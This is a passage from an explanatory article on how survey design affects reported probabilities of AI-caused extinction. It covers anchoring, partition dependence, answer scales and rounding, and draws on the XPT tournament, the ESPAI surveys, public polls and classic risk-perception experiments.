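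The remaining option is to make the whole scale logarithmic, which is sometimes necessary. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* describes an experiment in which everyone saw a fictional 2% risk on a logarithmic scale. One group saw only the scale, another also saw the risks of average people aged 50, 70 and 85, and a third saw how risk was spread across the UK population. A linear scale could not show that spread because so many people had a very low risk.

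A logarithmic answer scale creates two problems. It can't include zero, because zero is infinitely many tenfold steps away, so a respondent who thinks a catastrophe is impossible has to mark whatever lowest point the designer chose. The scale can also misrepresent respondents who have no opinion. Survey researchers suspect that many people who answer 50% mean "I don't know", and 50% is the middle of a linear scale. The middle of a logarithmic scale that runs from 100% down to 1 in 100 million is 1 in 10,000, so a respondent with no opinion who clicks there would appear to be confident that the risk is small.

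### Testing methods before using them on extinction

Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of FRI, has led a large experiment on how people forecast events with low and middling probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that some ways of asking were producing more accurate low-probability forecasts than others. At that point the team had forecasts from only a few hundred people, and he didn't know whether the result would hold up. He expected that examples of known events from across the whole range of probabilities would help, because people get little practice with chances like 1 in 10,000 in everyday life. But he also wanted to find out whether such examples anchor people and make their answers worse. He didn't know whether people forecast better when they think hard about a question or when they give the first number that comes to mind.

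Including events with moderate probabilities is a sensible precaution. If a test covers only rare hazards that people overestimate, any format that lowers the answers will look good, and one that lowered every answer a thousandfold could score best. That format would start to fail if the test included some more common events, so it counts in the magnifier scale's favour that it did not change estimates for colds.

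In 2023, Morris wrote that FRI also planned to pay top forecasters well to judge very small probabilities, and to check whether their judgements contradicted one another. It would then test them in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probabilities because they built the simulation. Pinsent expected forecasters to vary widely in how well they handle small probabilities, and suggested recalculating the tournament's results with those who do it badly excluded or given less weight.

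How far these results would apply to AI depends on why people's estimates are wrong. Someone who loses track of the zeros will probably do so whether the question is about lightning or extinction, and a format that fixes the problem for one should help with the other. Karger pointed out that Rodriguez hadn't known the figure for lightning before he told her, just as she didn't know the risk from AI. However, last year's lightning deaths are a good guide to this year's, and a better format can't make up for the lack of such a record for extinction.

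Karger proposed approaching the harder questions gradually. A researcher could first ask forecasters for the chance that lightning kills a random person this year, then for the chance 50 years from now. Past deaths are still relevant to the second question, but technology may have changed the risk by then, and forecasters have to estimate by how much.

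## Numbers shown before the answer

The lightning figure helped Rodriguez with bee stings because it gave her useful information about rare deaths, but even an irrelevant number can change people's answers.

An anchor is a number that people see before answering a question and that pulls their answers towards it. Researchers measure this effect by showing different numbers to different groups and then asking everyone the same question. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Although the numbers on the wheel were irrelevant to the question, the median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

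### How an anchor could move a tiny probability

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they have seen, adjust it towards something more plausible, and stop too soon. Suppose an expert would find any probability of AI-caused extinction between 0.01% and 1% believable. The expert would stop at 1% when adjusting down from 5%, but at 0.01%, a hundred times lower, when adjusting up from 1 in a million. If the believable range were 40% to 60%, as it might be for an everyday event, the starting number could change the answer by a factor of only 1.5. It can change small probabilities by a larger factor because a range that looks narrow in percentage points can cover several orders of magnitude.

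Another explanation is selective recall. Someone who considers whether the risk might be 5% thinks of ways that AI could kill everybody, while someone who considers 1 in a million thinks of remote islands and how hard it would be to reach them all. Each then answers from a one-sided set of reasons. If this explanation is right, the anchor changes the belief itself, at least for a while, so the change should also appear when people rate the risk in words or divide a budget between dangers. The change should be smaller among people who already know the arguments on both sides.

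The anchor may also distort how people use the response scale without changing what they believe. 1% looks modest after a page of 5% and 10% figures, but enormous after several 1-in-a-million events, so a respondent who then thinks extinction is "very unlikely" writes something far smaller. This distortion should be worst where people have little feel for the numbers, which includes nearly everything below 1%. It should not affect verbal ratings or the order in which people rank the risks.

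All of these could happen at once, and an experiment that collects one number per person can't separate them. Asking for a percentage and then a verbal rating would help. If the anchor moved only the percentage, that would be evidence against selective recall.

### Road deaths and electrocutions

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues ran the classic test on rare deaths in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). They asked 74 people, recruited through the University of Oregon's campus newspaper, how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They told 40 respondents that motor accidents kill 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution kills 1,000. Both figures were about right. They excluded four people from the analysis because their answers were extremely high or low.

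| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimate after seeing 50,000 | Estimate after seeing 1,000 | Ratio of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 | 4.3 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 | 2.0 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 | 2.3 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 3,280 | 2.0 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 | 1.2 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 97,701 | 0.8 |

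The estimates are geometric means, which are averages taken on a logarithmic scale so that a few huge answers don't dominate. The group that saw the motor-accident figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Its estimate for the typical cause was about twice the other group's, although its anchor was fifty times as high. The effect was strongest for rare causes. For the eight rarest, the group's estimates were 2.4 to 5.4 times as high, with the largest gap for poisoning by vitamins.

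Which anchor gave more accurate answers depended on the cause of death. Both groups greatly overestimated botulism, and the group given the lower anchor came closer to the truth. For heart disease, which both groups greatly underestimated, the higher anchor did slightly better. The two groups' average estimates were almost perfectly correlated across causes (0.98 on a logarithmic scale), so the anchors changed the general level of the answers far more than their order.

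These ratios give a rough idea of how an anchor might affect a forecast about AI. With the typical ratio, an expert who would say 0.1% after reading somebody else's answer of 0.1% would say about 0.2% after reading 5%. With the vitamin ratio, the expert would say about 0.5%. Neither effect is nearly large enough to turn a 1-in-a-million opinion into 3%. The effect could be stronger for AI, because people know something about how others die but have no experience of human extinction, but it would have to be very much stronger to produce a change that large.

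### The list that XPT participants received

A commenter on Rose Hadshar and FRI's summary of the tournament's AI forecasts looked back at the background material that participants had received. For AI risk, the material listed seven earlier estimates: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Since four of the seven were 5%, the commenter asked whether it was really a coincidence that the final median was close to that number.

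The AI experts finished at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%, although both groups had seen the same list. To explain the difference, the commenter suggested that the experts were subconsciously afraid to stray far from 5%. The commenter also suggested that superforecasters are better at resisting an anchor, and that they noticed most of the estimates came from effective altruism and might share a bias.

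The groups disagreed before they had talked to each other. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in the first, private round the superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 0.5% chance and the AI experts gave it 6%. A list that both groups received can't explain that gap alone. The experts then moved down to 3%, below the list's most common number of 5%, and the superforecasters finished at about a thirteenth of that number. The five AI experts who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts had a median of 0.24%, according to Hadshar. Five people is a very small sample, but some AI experts in the tournament clearly ended up far below 5%.

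These replies rule out the idea that the list pulled everybody to 5%, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that it raised everybody's answer somewhat. Without the list, the superforecasters might have said 0.1% and the experts 2%, and there would still be a gap between them. One participant remembered some of the earlier estimates as part of the question documentation. If forecasters read that before their first answer, the list could have affected the private 6% too.

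The same participant, who had put AI-caused extinction at 22%, thought the list might have worked in the opposite direction. They suspected that many others saw the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, and a similar prediction by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as the "doomer" position and didn't want to sound even crazier. If so, the list led some worried forecasters to give lower numbers than they believed.

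Carlsmith's method may also have influenced people. He broke the argument for catastrophe into steps and multiplied their probabilities. According to Hadshar, he gave 65% to powerful, goal-directed AI becoming possible and affordable by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to deploy it, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 65% to some of those systems seeking power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage. These multiply to about 14%. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which includes permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction, at about 5%. Another participant recalled that roughly an eighth of their group had copied this calculation with their own numbers.

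That participant speculated that the method leads to about 5% no matter who uses it, because people can't picture each step properly and drift towards 50%. This is plausible, since four steps at 50% multiply to about 6% and five to about 3%. Someone could reject Carlsmith's numbers, choose their own and still get an answer close to his.

The Forecasting Research Institute employee who commented under the institute's announcement thought that the wording of a question would affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The critic agreed that the effect would be smaller, but pointed out that it could be much smaller than the six orders of magnitude seen in the public survey and still be very large.

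There is some evidence that people who know the subject change their estimates less. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The survey asked for the probability that unimpeded AI development causes extinction or severe disempowerment. Among attendees with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. The study had no comparison group, and attendees heard hours of argument rather than glancing at a list. The experts may also have arrived with high estimates that left little room to rise. Still, the pattern fits what the FRI employee would expect.

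Even an expert's settled views may have been shaped by anchors. An expert who followed the debate before 2022 could easily have seen Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's 5% already. Removing the list from the documentation would then change the expert's answer little, because the numbers on it would already have influenced the expert's views.

### Anchor or evidence

Forecasters are supposed to consider what informed people think, so changing an answer after reading the list isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants argued about this. Karger described exchanges in which someone cited a philosopher's estimate and a superforecaster replied, "That's not evidence; that's just an opinion that you're deferring to."

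A workable test is that a number shown before the question should change the answer only as much as the information in it warrants. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.1% and then reads a 5% estimate from someone they consider equally well informed. Averaging the two gives about 2.6% on a linear scale and 0.7% on a logarithmic one, and either could be reasonable. If the 5% came from a wheel of fortune, the forecaster should stay at 0.1%.

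Researchers could run this test by randomly dividing respondents into three groups. One sees no number, another sees a wheel stop at 5%, and the last learns that 5% is the median from a survey of AI researchers. Any difference between the first two groups' answers is due to anchoring. If the third group's answers are even closer to 5%, its members are treating the survey result as evidence, though they may give it too much weight.

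The XPT list should have moved a careful reader less than seven independent estimates of the same event would. Four estimates of 5% count as four separate pieces of evidence only if the people behind them reached their conclusions independently, and the critic suspected that they hadn't. The estimates also covered different events. Hadshar notes that Ord's 10% is for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120, which is broader than extinction and allows twenty more years than the tournament's question. His 10% therefore can't simply be used as an estimate of extinction by 2100.

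The 1978 experiment allows a rough version of the same test, because its anchors were true and therefore informative. Respondents who saw the motor-accident figure guessed 586 electrocutions a year, against a true figure of about 1,000. Those who saw the electrocution figure guessed 33,884 motor deaths, against a true figure of over 50,000. So each figure was probably somewhat higher than the people who saw it would have guessed. If they had used it only as evidence that such deaths are more common than they thought, both groups should have raised their other estimates by similar amounts and ended up with roughly similar estimates. Instead, one group's typical estimate was twice the other's, which looks like anchoring.

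Even when forecasters use earlier estimates sensibly, their survey answers become less independent. A forecaster who goes from 1% to 3% out of respect for Ord and Carlsmith is partly reporting their opinions. Anyone who then cites Ord, Carlsmith and the XPT experts as separate sources that roughly agree is counting some of the same opinion more than once.

### Introductory text and the missing experiment

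A questionnaire's instructions can shift answers before respondents see any number. *Survey instructions bias perceptions of environmental health risks* (2024) reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 800 people in Ireland. The researchers randomly assigned them to read instructions that highlighted electromagnetic fields, carbon monoxide or no particular hazard. Everyone then rated the risks from a series of environmental hazards.

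Highlighting electromagnetic fields, a relatively unfamiliar hazard, raised people's ratings of that hazard and left the others unchanged. Highlighting carbon monoxide, which people know well, did not change its own rating but lowered the ratings of other hazards. The effects also appeared when people divided a policy budget among hazards. A distorted rating scale alone would not explain that, so the instructions seem to have changed how people thought about the risks, at least briefly.

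This suggests that a paragraph about AI catastrophe could raise the survey answers of people who have hardly thought about it, even if the paragraph contained no estimates. Mentioning familiar dangers such as lightning might also make extinction seem less worrying, however likely those dangers are. Both are guesses based on a study of household and environmental hazards, and we can't tell from its ratings whether a stated probability would change by a tenth or a thousandfold.

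The XPT could not measure the effect of its list because no group of participants answered without it. FRI's public survey came closer when it removed the rarest comparison events, but Karger described that as going back to the public with a different list, rather than randomly assigning people to lists. In September 2024 he said that FRI had not yet tried comparison events on experts or superforecasters. The debate over whether the list anchored the experts has therefore continued without a randomised experiment on the question they answered.

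Such an experiment could use the published estimates in Hadshar's summary, which run from 0.0005% to 10%, a 20,000-fold range, though their definitions and deadlines differ. Researchers could show some experts the low estimates, some the high ones and some none, and tell all of them that they were seeing a selection. If the groups' medians differed by a factor of two, as the typical estimates did in 1978, the XPT list would matter little to anyone deciding whether 3% is a serious risk, but if they differed by a factor of a hundred, the 3% would depend a good deal on what FRI had put in the documentation.

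## The options a question offers

Respondents who see no earlier estimates still see the answer options. A questionnaire about tomorrow's weather might ask for the chance of rain, or it might ask people to divide 100% among rain, snow, cloud and sunshine. Rain is equally likely in both cases, but people tend to give it a higher number in the first, where the only options are rain and no rain.

The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) studied this tendency for answers to drift towards an equal share for each category, which is known as partition dependence. They proposed that people start by treating all the categories as equally likely, then adjust too little for what they know. Tversky and Kahneman had described anchoring in much the same way, but here the starting number comes from the number of categories, and it doesn't have to appear in the question.

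### How strong the pull can be

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) linked this kind of drift to uncertainty. People who doubt that they have worked out the right probability give answers closer to a default, such as 50% for a yes-or-no question. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, expresses the idea as a formula:

report = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × default

The default is the share of categories that contain the event. It is 50% when people choose between "happens" and "doesn't happen", and 20% when the event is one of five outcomes. The weight *w* runs from 0, for someone who reports exactly what they believe, to 1, for someone who reports only the default.

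In one of four tests, Zihlmann asked 101 people how likely they were to rank first in a randomly composed group of four. Some gave the chance of ranking first or not, so their default, an even split between the options, was 50%. The others gave a probability for each of the four ranks, so their default was 25%. The average answer for ranking first was 38% with two options and 22% with four. Exactly one person in each group ranks first, so the correct average is 25%. Only a researcher using two options would have concluded that people were very overconfident.

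The two averages also let us estimate the weight. Raising the default by 25 percentage points raised the answers by 16, so *w* was about 0.64. With that weight, the formula gives the same underlying belief for both averages, about 17%. On this reading, people were underconfident, as Zihlmann concludes.

Zihlmann paid people equally for accuracy under both formats, so carelessness does not obviously explain the difference. The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. Sports bettors gave a team a 46% chance of winning under the higher default and 38% under the lower one. In a German central bank panel of 2,477 people, the average probability given to inflation between −2% and 2% was 9% under the higher default and 6% under the lower one. Of the four questions, the inflation question is the closest to a forecast of an unlikely event, and its average answer was 1.5 times as high under the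 higher default.

The next table shows how small probabilities would change under the formula if everybody put a weight of 0.2 on the default. The 0.2 is illustrative, because nobody has estimated that weight for questions about AI catastrophe.

| Belief | Report with five categories | Report with two categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
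| 10% | 12% | 18% |
| 50% | 44% | 50% |

With five categories, someone who believes 1% would report 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%. So a fairly weak pull toward 20% can turn a small belief into a number like those people quote for experts. The pull also hides nearly all the disagreement among sceptics. Someone who believes 1% thinks extinction is 10,000 times as likely as someone who believes 1 in a million, but with five categories they would report 4.8% and 4.0%.

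### ESPAI's questions about catastrophe

ESPAI offers a partial test because AI Impacts asked about very bad outcomes with different sets of options. One question told respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end of the survey, they also received one of three questions, chosen at random, that asked directly for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". These are the 2023 results, from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and Grace and colleagues:

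| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

If respondents drift towards an equal share for each option, they should give higher answers to the direct questions, where the default is 50%, than to the five-outcome question, where it is 20%. The means fit this prediction. The mean for the first direct question is 7.2 points higher than the mean for the five-outcome question. Since the default is 30 points higher, the formula gives an average weight of 0.24 on the default and an average belief of about 5.5%.

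The median answer was 5% to both the direct question and the five-outcome question, which doesn't fit the idea that the typical researcher's answer is pulled toward an even split among the options. A researcher who thought extinction practically impossible but put a weight of 0.1 on the even split would answer 5% to the direct question, where the split is 50%, and 2% to the five-outcome question, where it is 20%. Only a weight of zero would give the same answer to both. It seems more likely that a minority of respondents gave much higher answers to the direct question, which would raise the mean without changing the median. Some of them may have been unsure and answered near 50%, but others may have been very worried.

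Two other results also suggest that one weight can't describe everybody. If everyone had a weight of 0.2, nobody would put less than 4% on any of the five outcomes, but 36% of respondents gave 0% to extremely good outcomes, extremely bad outcomes, or both. And if unsure people move towards 50%, researchers who have hardly thought about the subject should give especially high answers to the direct questions. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, those who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as the whole group.

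These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the options, because the questions are also worded differently. The five-outcome question's "extremely bad" category is broader than extinction or severe disempowerment, and only that question assumes that the machines will exist. Both differences should make its answers higher than those to the direct questions, yet its mean was the lowest in the table. This is some evidence for partition dependence, but people were judging the "overall impact" of AI, and some may have given lower answers because they weighed its benefits against its dangers.

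The time frames don't match either. The five-outcome question is about the long run, one direct question is about the next 100 years, and the other two don't specify a time frame. Since the same people answered both kinds of question, some may have repeated their earlier number to stay consistent. That could have kept the medians close together even if the options would have led two separate groups to give different answers.

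The direct questions show that wording can change answers a lot even when the format stays the same. A catastrophe caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is one kind of catastrophe that AI advances could cause, so it can't be more likely than all kinds together. Yet the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. The 2022 survey had the same two medians, although fewer than 170 people answered each question that year. Respondents may have given loss of control a higher probability because it is easier to picture than "future AI advances".

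Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues that offered 524 machine learning researchers the same five outcomes. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, compared with 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys. Offering five outcomes therefore doesn't always produce a median of 5%, although a shared bias could have raised all four medians.

Answers can also change a lot between rounds even when the options stay the same. From 2022 to 2023, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The means for the two direct questions asked in both rounds moved by about one point or less. The wider choice of venues in 2023 is an unlikely cause of the drop, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two venues had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

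The 2023 figures are apparently still the latest available. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* from October 2025 described the results as "coming soon".

To isolate the effect of the options, AI Impacts could give some respondents six outcomes instead of five by splitting "extremely bad" into "human extinction" and "other extremely bad outcomes". The two new categories cover exactly what the old one covered, so their total should stay the same. If answers show partition dependence, the total would rise, because an equal split gives two categories out of six 33%, compared with 20% for one out of five. If respondents give the equal split a weight of 0.2, someone who believes the probability is 1% would report about 7.5% instead of 4.8%.

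### Where the answer scale starts and ends

Many surveys offer ranges to tick instead of asking for a number. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One group saw ranges from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". Another saw ranges from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". About 16% of the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with about 38% of the second.

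Schwarz and colleagues proposed that respondents assume researchers base the scale on how much television people usually watch, and so treat its middle as typical. Someone who doesn't remember their viewing hours but thinks they watch about an average amount ticks a box near the middle. Most people have even less information to draw on when the question is about extinction, so they may treat a middle box as the ordinary opinion and move up or down from there depending on how worried they feel.

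Paul Slovic and John Monahan (1995) found a similar problem with probabilities. They gave people short descriptions of psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm somebody. People gave lower estimates when the scale had more room for small probabilities. The scale affected forensic clinicians, who assess such patients professionally, much as it affected the public. This suggests that knowing a subject well doesn't prevent the effect, although AI researchers may be more used to working with numbers.

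Kestin and Soares adapted ESPAI's first direct question for a survey of a Harvard audience. They replaced the blank space with seven ranges, each with a verbal label. The lowest range covered everything under 5%, so people who thought extinction very unlikely had to choose the same answer as people who thought it impossible. The other six ranges were divided at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%.

The tournament's AI experts (3%), its superforecasters (0.38%) and a member of the public who said 1 in 30 million would all have ticked the lowest box. Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint for their numerical analysis, so all three answers would have counted as 2.5%. The labels also guide the choice, since someone who thinks extinction is "possible but unlikely" and chooses by label would report a probability of 20% to 40%.

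Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% box and the mean was 50.5%. Ticking boxes at random would have produced a mean of 50%, the average of the seven midpoints, so a mean near 50% on this scale can't be used by itself to distinguish strong concern from guessing. The match is not evidence that these people guessed. They had chosen to attend a talk about the danger, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

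Kestin and Soares list several likely reasons why their audience's median was ten times ESPAI's, including the answer ranges, the audience's self-selection, progress in AI since 2023, and an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". They could have measured how much the ranges contributed by letting a random half of the audience answer with any percentage.

### How polls of the public collect answers

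Pollsters have used several methods to ask the public about AI and extinction:

| Poll | What respondents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US | Gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | Commonest answer about 1%, median about 15% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, US, 2025 | Chose a verbal label for how likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% said "somewhat" or "very" likely |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Picked up to three likely causes of extinction from a list | About 17% picked AI or robots |
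| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Wrote in three likely causes of extinction | 9% named AI |

In an American survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common answer was 1% but the median was 15%. This can happen because the most common answer may come from a small share of respondents. If a fifth of them say 1% and the rest are spread between 2% and 90%, then 1% is the most common answer even though most people give far higher numbers. A journalist could truthfully report either figure as what Americans tend to say, and readers would get very different impressions. The median is also more than seven times the 2% that FRI's college graduates gave for the same event when they answered in percentages, so changing the sample and the questionnaire can make a large difference even without a switch to the 1-in-X format.

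*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the Yahoo News poll, which gave 1,770 adults answer options in words instead of numbers. The 53% who chose "somewhat" or "very" likely are a share of people, not an estimate of the risk. Based on the Rethink Priorities median, if both samples had held the same beliefs, these would have been roughly the people who put the risk at 15% or more. On that reading, many Americans call a danger "somewhat likely" when they think it probably won't happen. The polls asked different questions at different times, so this is only a guess about what the labels meant to people.

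Putting AI on a list may make people more likely to choose it. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and estimated that 9% of the population would name AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies public awareness of these dangers, asked a similar open question and got 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands. When YouGov gave Britons a list instead, about 17% chose AI or robots.

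Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 58% writing it in and 38% picking it from the list. Rethink Priorities thinks this may be because its respondents nearly always named three causes, while YouGov's picked about two on average. A larger share picked AI from the list than wrote it in, even though people made fewer choices from the list, which makes the AI result more striking. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it, or that they do think of it but worry about looking silly. In the second case, the open question would understate their concern. The order of the main dangers was similar under both methods, with nuclear war, climate change and pandemics ahead of AI.

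### The dispute over three scenarios

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the options in a question FRI had put to its expert panel. The question was about the speed of AI progress, not catastrophe. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as "best matching" what had happened.

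The critic's main complaint was that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours in 2025. It can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists could not choose stagnation or small improvements. The critic thought this could anchor their answers, because people who see ambitious progress labelled "slow" may expect more progress than they otherwise would.

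A co-author of the report replied, noting that forum posts by FRI affiliates are not official positions. The co-author argued that "best matching" covers everything slower than the slow scenario, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. FRI had designed the question to be short, which meant leaving out extreme possibilities, and other questions in the survey covered a wider range. People also disagree about what counts as slow, and according to the co-author, some thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

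The critic replied that sophisticated respondents can still be anchored, and that testing a single version of a question can't measure the effect of its options. The critic cited the 750,000-fold drop in FRI's public survey to show how large such effects can be. The author thought this mixed up two problems, because the drop concerned how people express very low probabilities, while framing is mostly about how a question is phrased. But the author agreed that framing always matters and said FRI was testing for it within the panel.

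The critic also objected to how FRI reported the results. FRI had written that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario a 28% chance, but the panellists had predicted what share of a vote each scenario would receive. A forecaster who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" answers 30%, whether they are certain of that share or think it only slightly more likely than not. The critic compared this to an election forecast, where a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning.

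At first, the author defended the use of probabilities. Asking about the panel's eventual vote gave FRI a result it could check, so it could reward accurate predictions even though the underlying question was vague. But another forum user, titotal, took up the objection, and by early December FRI had changed the report. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

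FRI's correction doesn't settle whether the three options affected the answers, but an experiment could. A random half of the panel would be given a fourth scenario with little or no progress. If the author is right that panellists already counted such outcomes as "slow", that half's average shares for the two lowest scenarios should add up to about the original 28%. If the total is clearly higher, leaving out the fourth option affected the answers, though the cause could be either a pull towards equal shares or the removal of an anchor.

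## Rounding to 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%

When a question leaves a blank for a percentage instead of offering options, most people write a round number such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%, and hardly anyone writes 4% or 7%. Survey researchers call this heaping.

Respondents who answer 5% can mean different things by it. One may believe the risk is about 4% and round to 5%. Another may think the risk is somewhere between 1% and 15% and write 5% to give a rough idea of its size. Similarly, some people who answer 50% think extinction is as likely as not, while others have no opinion and use "fifty-fifty" to mean "who knows?" Ideally, an analyst would adjust the rounded answer slightly, replace the rough one with a range, and treat "who knows?" as no answer, but an analyst can't tell from the numbers alone what each respondent meant.

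### Fifty-fifty

Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found suspiciously many answers of 50% in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The excess vanished when respondents saw a scale with explicit response options instead of a blank. Fischhoff and De Bruin concluded that a blank leads some people to write 50 when they have no idea.

Some respondents have answered 50% and then contradicted that answer within a minute. The US Health and Retirement Study (HRS) has interviewed older Americans every two years since 1992. In one wave, 23% of respondents gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75, but 63% of those people then said that living to 75 and dying before it were not equally likely, which implies that about one in seven of all respondents gave a 50% they didn't mean. *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism* (Comerford,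 2021) cites these figures from work by Michael Hurd.

An early version of Kleinjans and van Soest's *Rounding, Focal Point Answers and Nonresponse to Subjective Probability Questions* (2014) modelled the answers to four HRS questions and found that rounding, rather than a lack of belief, could explain almost all the 50s on three of them. Someone who believes the probability is 40%, for example, would answer 50% if they rounded very coarsely. A later version covered six questions and concluded that 50s with no belief behind them matter for some of the questions.

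In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. A survey about AI could easily add the same follow-up to find out which answers respondents consider good estimates.

There is no safe way to correct for surplus 50s in a survey about AI without some idea of how the answers would otherwise look. According to Comerford, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, moved surplus 50s to parts of the scale where answers were unusually scarce compared with a smooth curve. But opinions about AI catastrophe may really be lumpy, with one cluster of people near zero and another near even odds, so a smooth curve may be the wrong comparison.

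### Heaps in national surveys

The HRS has asked so many probability questions that it shows how people use a percentage scale in general. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, analysed its waves from 2002 to 2014, which contain an average of 107 answers per person. Here are their figures for four of the questions, with the few people who gave no answer left out:

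| Chance that … | 50% | 0% or 100% | Other multiples of ten | Other multiples of five | Any other number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the US has an economic depression within ten years | 23% | 15% | 40% | 14% | 1% |
| the respondent lives to 75 | 22% | 20% | 39% | 13% | 1% |
| the stock market is higher in a year | 34% | 9% | 39% | 10% | 2% |
| the respondent pays over $8,000 in medical costs next year | 8% | 26% | 42% | 16% | 7% |

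The last column matters most for small probabilities. Even for large medical bills, which most people consider unlikely, only 7% of answers were numbers like 2% or 3%. However, about half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while only about 5% did the opposite.

Respondents with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less, so AI researchers may round less than the average older American, but they probably still round a lot. In a forecasting project whose participants mostly had postgraduate training, about three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five.

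For *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys* (2025), Dovern and Glas asked households why they had rounded their answers. In the July 2024 survey, run by Germany's central bank, households divided 100% among ranges of future inflation. Of 2,972 households, 92% used only multiples of five. Among the 2,174 that gave a main reason for rounding, 41% said the round numbers were what they actually expected, 24% said they had wanted to simplify, and only 14% said they had been uncertain.

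That makes it hard to treat a round number as a sign of uncertainty. Households that said they had rounded because they were unsure spread their probabilities no more widely, on average, than other rounders. The 41% are also hard to reconcile with the idea that everybody has an exact belief and then rounds it. Perhaps many people think in round numbers from the start, although they may also have picked the reason that sounded most respectable. Inflation is familiar, so the share who round because they are unsure could be much higher when the question is about extinction.

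### From a number to a range

In 2010, the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed a way to estimate how much each person rounds. An analyst can't infer this from a single 50%, but can from the person's answers to many questions. If somebody has answered thirty questions using only 0, 50 and 100, their 50% could stand for almost anything in the middle of the scale. If they have also given 20 and 70, they can evidently answer to the nearest 10. The analyst finds the finest level of detail the person uses, assumes they round every answer to that level, and replaces each answer with the range of beliefs that would round to it.

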